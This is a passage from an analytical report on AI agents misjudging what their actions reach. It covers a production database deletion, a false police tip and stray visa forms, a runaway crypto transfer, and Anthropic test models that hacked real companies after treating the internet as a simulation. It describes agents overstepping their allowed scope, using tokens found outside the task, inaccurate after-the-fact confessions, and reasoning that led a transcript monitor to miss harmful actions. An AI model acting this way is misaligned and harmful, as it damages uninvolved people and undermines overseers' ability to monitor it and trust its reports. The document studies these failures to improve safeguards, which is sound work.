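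An experiment could do this by varying the format of the output separately from what happens to it. Each model would get the same requests, worded the same way, in six conditions:

| | Told nothing | Told the output will run | Told the output will not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | A | B | C |
| **Tool call** | D | E | F |

The harness would make these statements true. In B and E, it would run whatever command the model wrote on an isolated copy. In C and F, it would only show the command to a person. Condition B is possible because a harness can execute ordinary text, as Gurram's did. Only the model's first output would count, because later outputs could depend on results it had already seen.

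If the cause is training that did not reach tool calls, models should produce more harmful outputs in the bottom row than in the top row, whatever they know about execution. If the cause is ignorance, harmful calls should fall sharply in E, and D should look more like F. The result could be expressed as

share of execution assumed = (F − D) / (F − E)

where each letter stands for the rate of harmful calls in that condition. Suppose a model makes harmful calls 50% of the time when told they will not run, 10% when told they will, and 40% when told nothing. The share is 0.25, which means that without being told, the model behaves much more as if its calls do nothing than as if they run. A share near 1 would mean that it already assumes execution.

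If E and F are almost equal, the fraction is useless, because the model behaves in much the same way whether or not its calls run. The experimenters could then copy each run and ask the model in the copy whether its next output will execute. A model that answers correctly has the information but is not acting on it, perhaps because it gives the harm no weight or because it has a gap like the one in the maze.

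Telling a model that its output will run could also make it more careful just because the sentence sounds like a warning. This is a serious concern because changes in the system prompt moved GPT-5.2's share of safe runs by as much as 57 percentage points. Another condition should therefore contain an equally stern sentence unrelated to execution, such as one saying that the records are confidential.

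In the three refusal studies, the model should refuse the harmful requests whether or not anything executes its output, so it could get a perfect score without knowing which is the case. A better test would use requests whose answers are harmless as text and damaging only if executed. For example, a user might ask for a sample command that deletes old_logs, a folder that also holds last month's invoices. A model that tracks execution should simply write the command in C and F, but list the folder's contents or ask a question first in B and E. Training to refuse harmful requests helps little here, because deleting old log files is an ordinary request.

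The same set-up could measure false claims of having acted. Experimenters would ask the model for a program's output, give it a tool for running code in only some trials, and count how often it claimed to have run the program when it had not.

Running commands on a copy would test whether a model accounts for execution, but not whether it can recognise a live target. Some models failed to recognise one in the 2026 security tests, despite evidence that the network was real.

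## Accidents in which an agent was wrong about what its output would reach

In a real accident, unlike an experiment that runs commands on a copy, nobody controls which target is live, and the records are usually worse. In the best-documented accidents of 2026, the agents seem to have known that their outputs would take effect, but they were wrong about what those outputs would reach, and sometimes about whether anyone could undo the result.

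### Commands

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and customer-record software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then deleted the volume with a single request that took nine seconds.

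The volume held the customers' live data. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed those too. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

The agent searched for a token to make its request work, so it presumably expected the request to run. It was wrong about what the request would affect. When Crane asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It may also have been wrong about whether anyone could reverse the deletion, or may never have considered the question.

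Even Railway still couldn't tell Crane more than 30 hours later whether it could recover the data. PocketOS did eventually get the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. The recovery came too late for people who arrived at rental counters on Saturday morning to collect cars and found that the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

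Alexey Grigorev's accident happened a couple of months earlier. He runs DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free data engineering courses, and was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes servers according to a file listing everything it manages. Grigorev had made the mistake of moving to a new computer without copying that file, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and started to build duplicates. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer. The agent put the old file back, which listed the live course site, and then told Terraform to destroy everything on the list. This deleted the site, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, restored the database about a day later.

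This was also a mistake about reach, but the agent's own actions helped cause it. Destroying everything the file listed was a reasonable way to clean up while it listed only the duplicates. The same command became disastrous once the agent replaced the file. An agent can therefore start a task with accurate channel knowledge and make it out of date by its own actions, so a check at the beginning is not enough.

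### Web forms

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form there, indicating it might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

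Anthropic disclosed the wider group of incidents on 9 October, without naming the organisations involved. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" as one of four types of behaviour. The others were running commands on a server through a software flaw, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and the behaviour as much less severe than the intrusions during its security tests.

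It is harder to say which channel question the model got wrong in this case, because two explanations fit the same submission. The model may have treated the form as part of an exercise and assumed that no real investigator would receive the tip, which would be a mistake about reach. But Anthropic had told it to perform tasks on web pages, so it may have known that the form would go through and followed its instructions.

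The task also made an accident likely. Suppose one web page in a thousand has a form where a made-up entry could do harm. A model that fills in whatever it finds on 1,000 random pages has a 63% chance of reaching at least one such form. To avoid harm, it would have to recognise the form after hundreds of harmless pages.

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude models also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live website after practice environments failed to load. According to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026), the models submitted one in May and 19 in August, and the department had processed none of them when they came to light. A practice copy of a visa form is useful because it resembles the real one, which also makes the two easy to confuse.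 But if a model went to the real site because the copy would not load, it may have known that it had left the practice environment.

Anthropic's explanation supports the second possibility. It attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune also describes Claude submitting forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. An agent that follows an instruction to stop before submitting does no harm, even if it is wrong about which site it is on. If it ignores the instruction, telling it that the site is real may not help.

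Many agents have overstepped while correctly judging what their output would reach. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case partly by how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond its task, and 25 of the cases also involve some deception. The visa forms case may be more like these than like PocketOS.

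### A mistaken transfer

The agent Lobstar Wilde knew that it was handling real money. Its creator, Nik Pash, had given it a Twitter account, access to trading tools and a wallet holding $50,000. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in its name and sent it 5% of the supply. It began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged it for money online.

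Then the agent's software crashed. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traces the crash to a tool name over a 200-character limit, which made the whole conversation impossible to load. He started a new conversation and told the agent to read its old ones. It recovered its personality and its habit of giving money away, but not the knowledge that it already owned a large number of tokens.

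In February 2026, a stranger asked for 4 units of the currency Solana, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its own tokens and then checked its balance. That balance was

tokens after purchase = tokens already held + tokens just bought

The agent didn't count the tokens it already held. It saw 52 million tokens, concluded that it had just bought them all, and sent every one to the stranger. Pash puts their value at about $450,000. At that price, the intended $300 would have bought only about 35,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 1,500 times what it intended. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000. The sale probably brought in so little because there were too few buyers at the quoted price.

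The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the error to a misreading of the stranger's request. Pash's more detailed account attributes it to a mistake about the wallet's balance. If he is right, the agent was right that the transfer would run and that the wallet was live, but wrong about how much of the wallet the transfer would take. Nobody could reverse the transfer, because the blockchain (the shared public ledger that records such payments) has no way to cancel one.

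Checking the balance before as well as after the purchase would have revealed the mistake, as would a preview showing that the transfer would empty the wallet. A label identifying the wallet as live would not have helped. A developer could not have written the missing fact into the system prompt, because the agent acquired the tokens while it was running. OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agent, prompts a model to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.

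### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues produced similar mistakes under closer observation in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026, they gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and a shared chat server. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run any shell command, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files that held their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven main cases and was designed to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do.

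The agents' first task was to send unsolicited email to real people. They received only the names of other lab members and an instruction to send each a greeting. Some failed to find the right address until a person redirected them. Later, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered. Its instructions gave no condition for stopping, and it did not take its earlier replies into account. The researchers revised the instruction over several days and finally limited the agent to unread messages. The repeated replies did little more than annoy the recipients, but an agent with the same flaw and a customer list could annoy thousands of people before anyone noticed.

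In one case, Natalie Shapira emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for doing so. After she pressed it, Ash proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved the reset and confirmed when Ash asked again. Ash then wiped the email software on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone.

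Ash was wrong in two ways about what its reset would affect. Contrary to Ash's report, the email was still in the mailbox on the servers of Proton, the email provider, which the local reset did not touch. Ash also had not foreseen that it would lose access to its email, and its owner had to set up the software again by hand. Shapira and colleagues compare the second mistake to the frame problem, the classic AI problem of specifying what an action changes and what it leaves alone.

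Ash could sometimes predict such effects when someone asked. A researcher asked it to keep monitoring a file, and it started two background programs with no condition for stopping. When the researcher then asked what would happen if it did the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create programs that would be hard to shut down. But it left its own two running and offered to build a larger version. Like the small model in the maze, Ash had a relevant fact but did not act on it.

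Another agent, Flux, mistook its own earlier chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare. Flux took about six minutes to work out what had happened. Its mistake resembles that of Byrnes's hypothetical oracle, which attributes its own effects to another machine just like it. Unlike the oracle, Flux had not been designed to think its outputs did nothing.

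Other failures in the study had less to do with the channel. Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner, and most of them had nothing to do with him. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number, but then disclosed the full email containing it. Both agents could have known exactly who would receive the information, but they failed to check whether that person was entitled to it or failed to notice what they were sending.

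### Broad permissions and missing confirmation steps

Crane mostly blames the token's permissions and Railway's interface, rather than the model or its guess. He had created the token so that his team could add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it also allowed anyone holding it to delete data. Railway's interface accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation or checking whether the volume held live data. Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to live systems, though by Crane's account nobody made that decision knowingly. On this explanation, what the agent believed hardly matters, because the same guess would have produced an error message if the token had worked only for web addresses.

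The same can be said of the other accidents:

| Accident | What the agent probably got wrong | A limit that could have prevented it | A fact that could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which system the deletion would reach | A token that manages only web addresses | The volume held live data |
| Course site | What the list contained | Deletion protection on the live database | The restored file listed the live site |
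| Police tip | Perhaps whether a real recipient existed | A block on submitting forms to outside sites | The form went to the police |
| Lobstar Wilde | How much the transfer included | A cap on each payment | The wallet already held millions of tokens |
| Ash's reset | Where the email was, and who needed the software | Approval from the owner | The mailbox was on Proton's servers |

Either column would probably have been enough in most of these cases, so there is no need to choose between the two explanations. The agent's belief helps explain why it acted, and its permissions explain why the action did so much damage. Limits have the advantage of working even when the agent is mistaken, careless or malicious. Crane himself argues that a system prompt can only advise an agent and that the service receiving a command has to enforce the rules. He also wants confirmation steps that an agent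 cannot complete by itself, and backups stored away from the disk they protect.

But limits also depend on somebody having the right information. Crane could not have restricted a power he did not know the token had. If he had described the token in the agent's system prompt, he would have written that it managed web addresses, and the agent would have had false information from a trusted source. A website that accepts tips from the public cannot restrict who sends them the way a hosting company can restrict a token, so any limit has to be in the agent's own harness.

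Confirmation has a similar weakness, because a person who is as wrong about the target as the agent will approve the mistake. Grigorev could have stopped his agent, but its plan to delete the duplicates through Terraform seemed sensible to him. An agent can also ask the wrong person, as Ash did when it asked someone who did not own the email account to confirm the reset.

Blocking an agent can also lead it to look for another route. When the PocketOS agent ran into mismatched login details, it searched for a token that would let it delete a volume. If the first token had failed, the agent might have stopped or searched for another.

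The permissions explanation is more damaging to a broader claim, that these accidents show how often agents misjudge their reach. Public accidents come from systems where nothing stopped the agent. Roughly,

number of accidents = risky actions × P(wrong guess) × P(nothing stops it)

Accident counts alone don't show how often agents are wrong about what their output will reach, because safeguards stop some of the mistakes. Suppose agents take a million risky actions and ten end in accidents. The agents might have guessed wrong once in 1,000 actions, with safeguards missing one wrong guess in 100, or once in 10,000 actions, with safeguards missing one in 10. The agents' error rate is ten times higher in the first case, but the number of accidents is the same. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the wrong guesses that ended in an error message, and people rarely write about those.

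*Agents of Chaos* has the same limitation. Its agents had unrestricted shell access, and people other than their owners could give them instructions, although OpenClaw's security advice warns against this setup. A well-protected system might have stopped many of their mistakes.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

The PocketOS agent's written explanation drew much of the attention. In it, the agent said it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as the agent going on the record, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, when asked why it had done it. By then the model's context contained the outcome, the safety rules and the owner's demand for an explanation. A model would naturally continue that text with an apology for failing to check, whether or not it had formed any view of the target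 beforehand.

How much a confession should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if it is true. Suppose there are two possibilities: the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, or it never considered the question. Start by giving each a 50% chance. If an agent that had guessed would write such a confession 95% of the time, and one that had not would write it 90% of the time, the chance that it guessed becomes

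0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

The confession changed the estimate by about one percentage point. It would be strong evidence only if agents that had not guessed rarely claimed to have guessed, and nothing in the PocketOS case suggests that such claims are rare.

The safety rule the agent quoted suggests that it was fitting its answer to the accusation. The rule forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command. The rule's purpose clearly extends to the deletion, but an agent recalling why it acted would have no obvious reason to say it had broken this rule, while an agent composing an apology would. The Verge also warned readers to be skeptical of the details, since some came from the chatbot itself.

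The other agents' accounts were no more reliable. Lobstar Wilde announced that it had tried to send a beggar $4, but Pash says the agent meant to send about $300. It may have confused four dollars with four units of Solana. The day after Ash wiped its own email software at the request of someone who was not its owner, it posted that the episode confirmed it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures".

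A confession can still be useful as a list of claims to check. Logs can show whether the agent opened the documentation or whether anyone asked it to delete the volume, but not whether it silently guessed that the volume belonged to staging, which is the claim that matters most here. The task provides better evidence that the PocketOS agent misjudged what its output would reach, because destroying the customers' database would do nothing to fix a login problem in staging. This inference doesn't depend on the agent's apology.

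Reasoning that the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced it. Researchers could also use resampling, which means restarting the model from a chosen point in the recorded run, often with the record edited. They would restart it many times from just before the deletion, and in half the runs they would add a line saying that the volume holds live customer data. If the agent deleted the volume in 60 of 100 runs without the line and 3 of 100 with it, the original deletion probably happened because the agent lacked that fact. If the numbers were 60 and 55, the agent would probably have deleted the volume even if someone had told it what was there.

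## The 2026 security tests in which models took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes resampling experiments of this kind on real incidents. During security tests, four Claude models broke into the live systems of real organisations, and two of them repeatedly wrote that those systems were simulated. Anthropic replayed the runs to test whether the models would have acted differently if they had better understood what environment they were in.

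The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target computer. A company called Irregular built the exercises. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In all four prompts, it told the models that they had no internet access, but it did not list the systems they were allowed to attack. A configuration mistake had left the internet connected, and neither company noticed until July. (In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had turned on internet access deliberately, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).)

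### The four incidents

Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. About 30 actions into the run, it found login details that gave it access to the internet. It then set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company's computers to install it. Publishing there requires an account, which requires an email address, and the model took more than a thousand actions trying to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

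It eventually succeeded, and 15 outside computers installed the package in the hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. One firm's computer leaked login details to the model, which used them to enter the firm's live database.

An internal research model, similar in ability to Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet, wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether it was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model assumed neighbouring computers were other contestants' targets, attacked them and got into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

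Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. Four runs of this exercise attacked the same company.

The first of the four incidents happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a machine that it took for part of the exercise and read one person's private information. Anthropic found this incident last because its first search, of 141,006 runs, had missed a batch of runs with internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found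 no other case as serious.

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. According to Anthropic, no model hid evidence or pursued any goal besides the flag. All four acted as if their commands would run, but they were wrong about what the commands would reach or whether they had permission to reach it.

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the first three incidents to a false belief, caused by the set-up, that everything the models could reach was part of the exercise. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There was a good case for this view, because Anthropic had given the models false information, and security exercises are often realistic, so a realistic target does not prove that the exercise has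 ended.

One detail in the July account fits this explanation less well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then gave two reasons to think the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and the computers' clocks showed 2026. The model presumably took 2026 for the future because its training data ended earlier. If so, knowing how old its training data was would have helped it identify its target.

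By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two failures in the models themselves, though the company was still investigating. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. Recklessness means being willing to risk harm in pursuit of a task, without aiming to gain power. Anthropic also wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what Claude had said.

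These explanations predict different results in the replays. If a false belief alone caused the attack, clear evidence that the target was real should stop it. A biased model might still conclude that the target was simulated despite that evidence. A reckless model might accept that the target could be real and attack it anyway.

### Evidence that changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly labelled new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It treated 72% as simulated and did not address the question for the other 27%.

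So the model could recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% overstates its bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't seen a prompt that ruled out internet access. A model that trusts its prompt should give less weight to a realistic web page, but enough realistic outputs should still outweigh the prompt. Suppose the model starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance that the prompt is wrong, and each realistic output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the outputs are independent, ten of them raise the chance to about 50%, and twenty raise it to 99.9%. They are not fully independent, because a good enough simulation would produce all of them. Even so, the model never ran a systematic test.

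Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this most often, about 88% of the time, shortly after it committed to publishing the package. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400.

Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model then said it was certain the environment was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure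 a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In the clean-up example, where the possible loss was 400 times the gain, even a 1% chance would be four times too high to justify going ahead.

The replays tested whether clearer evidence would have changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic restarted the model at action 58, when it was exploring the network, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. Anthropic then edited or inserted a tool output, for example by changing certificate details, to make the systems look more clearly real or more clearly simulated, and let the model continue for five turns.

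At action 67, signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever signs it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, with no clear effect of the evidence. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

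"Might be real" can mean a passing doubt or near-certainty, so the 88% doesn't measure how likely the model thought the target was to be real. When Anthropic asked the model at the end of the replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might 17% of the time after signs of reality and 10% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the added evidence changed what the model wrote much more than what it believed. But a model that writes that its target might belong to a stranger has reason to check before attacking, even if it thinks the chance is only one in ten.

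Adding one unambiguous line to the tool output worked much better. In it, Anthropic stated that the target was a live host on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. With this line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This counts against the idea that the model was indifferent to real harm. It seems to have been unwilling to attack a target it knew to be real, but willing to treat a target as simulated until told otherwise. The line might also have worked partly as a warning, since Anthropic does not report a comparison with an equally stern line about something else.

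In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a message from the user stating that only systems explicitly named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently the model had seen it:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps doing something mainly because it has already been doing it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the runs of the internal research model and Opus 4.7. This is a problem for developers who put facts about the target only in the system prompt, because an agent may do something dangerous a thousand actions after reading them. A harness could keep the facts recent by repeating them with each tool result, but nobody has shown that an agent would still take account of a line it had seen a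 thousand times.

The original prompts also made a false claim about the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state limits as instructions. In its August advice, it gives the example of writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the internet turns out to be available, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake.

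Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 noticed signs that its target was real but remarked only that its next step would work whether the target was real or simulated. None of these steps was harmful. The remark is correct for a model whose only goal is to capture the flag. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, finding out whether the target is real has no value of information for such a model, because the answer would not change its decision. That may be why Mythos 5 never investigated the question properly, even though it could recognise the evidence.

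### Internal activity and monitors

Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. To do this, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into written descriptions. The model's reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. For example, when the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, the description mentioned a real one.

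A separate measure compared the model's internal activity with the average activity that comes before particular words. Activity associated with words of doubt, such as "probably" and "perhaps", appeared at 11.6% of the positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Both results suggest the model had doubts it didn't state, but the difference is small, and the autoencoders sometimes invent content. Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

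There is clearer evidence that the model's written reasoning could mislead others. Anthropic uses a monitor based on a Claude model to check transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. An agent that mistakes a real target for a simulated one can therefore cause an accident and also stop a safeguard from detecting it.

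Other safeguards did better. The software that checks proposed actions in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic's newer monitors, which check specifically for attempts to leave a test environment and can stop the model, reliably caught these behaviours.

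### The internal research model's lucky stop

In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three then under review, stopped when it recognised a real company. The replays make this look more like luck. Restarted from the same point, the model stood down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic then changed what the model saw, or wrote the opening words of its reasoning for it:

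| Change before the replay | Stood down within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | 100% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that it is simulated | 0% |

In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the added sentence named the move to make. The statement that the target was real gave the model only a fact, and the model worked out for itself that it should stop. Facts about a target can therefore control what an agent does, at least if they appear in its own reasoning. Getting them there is harder, because the model already had the evidence and usually did not conclude from it that the target was real.

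It is also unclear how dangerous a 5.5% chance of stopping is. If the model had another, independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 400 actions 90% of the time. But if the model continues for the same reason each time, most runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

When Anthropic replayed the stretch of the run in which the internal research model had decided that the internet was a replica, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. The evidence was somewhat mixed, since some certificates were demonstrably genuine but some replies arrived implausibly fast. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence to be a sign of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. That gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, but the internal research model's figures come only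 from the stretch in which it was actively considering the question.

When Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real systems and always started looking for a simulated target instead. Anthropic infers that a model that keeps trying to finish its task, with no way to abandon it, will tend to eventually mistake a real target for a simulated one.

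Giving the model a way to quit made a large difference. Anthropic edited the instructions to include a command that would end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the model had this command at the point where its target disappeared, it gave up within four turns in every replay. When it had the command while debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, so a working quit command might have prevented that incident too. Developers who want an agent to admit that a target may be real should probably make sure the agent isn't then stuck with an impossible task.

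Whenever Anthropic suggested that the model's reasoning had been biased, the model also conceded this at least partly, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. The PocketOS confession is a reason to treat these answers with caution, because the question described the bias before asking about it. A more telling question was whether the model would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered that it would not in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

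### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the website was real and had real users, but concluded that the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise's network and the name matched. Anthropic asked the model at various points whether the company was real, and it answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

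When asked what it was attacking, the model gave an average probability of 47% that the system belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated real company. In replays of key moments, the model's reasoning mentioned ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

Anthropic added different pieces of information to the record just before the attack and counted what the model did next:

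| Added information | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the target was real made no clear difference, as one would expect of a model that had already identified it as real. Evidence about permission nearly stopped the attack, and a direct prohibition stopped it completely. Labeling the environment "live" would have been useless here. The label would have needed to identify the owner or state that the owner had not agreed to a test.

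The early version of Opus 4.6 seems to have made a similar mistake, though Anthropic has examined its run less closely. The model treated the targets as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages in its reasoning and raised the possibility of an unrelated third party in only 1%. It did not call the targets simulated or ask whether it had permission in any of the passages.

### Newer models and a simulated version of the test

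Anthropic tested whether newer models would have behaved better by having Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 take over the recorded runs just before the harmful decisions. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the malicious package, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours, Mythos 5.1 held back in about 75% of replays and Opus 5 in almost none. At the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays and Opus 5 in none.

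These replays cover only one or a few turns, and the newer models had to continue from another model's decisions. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated exercise that models played from the start, in which they could get the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic ran a second set of tests in ordinary areas of computing, such as software and data engineering, where the model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, and how often it tried to leave the sandbox.

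| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

By these figures, Sonnet 4.6 left its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do so. Mythos 5 stands out for severely harmful actions. The sandbox results suggest that the problem also occurs in models that have not been told to hack anything.

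In every simulated run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or companies it encountered were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that they were in a simulation. For these two models,

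P(harmful action) = P(concludes it is a simulation) × P(harmful action, given that conclusion)

Both factors were lower than for Mythos 5. A more accurate view of the environment would lower the first, and more caution would lower the second.

These rates are hard to interpret because the models were right that they were in a simulation, and nobody was hurt. A model that acted badly only in simulations, and could always recognise one, would be harmless despite a terrible score. But the incidents show that models can't always recognise a simulation, so a habit of treating simulated targets as acceptable to attack is dangerous even if it is defensible in any particular test. The rates probably overstate how often this would happen elsewhere, because Anthropic's automated tester adjusts the situation to draw out bad behaviour.

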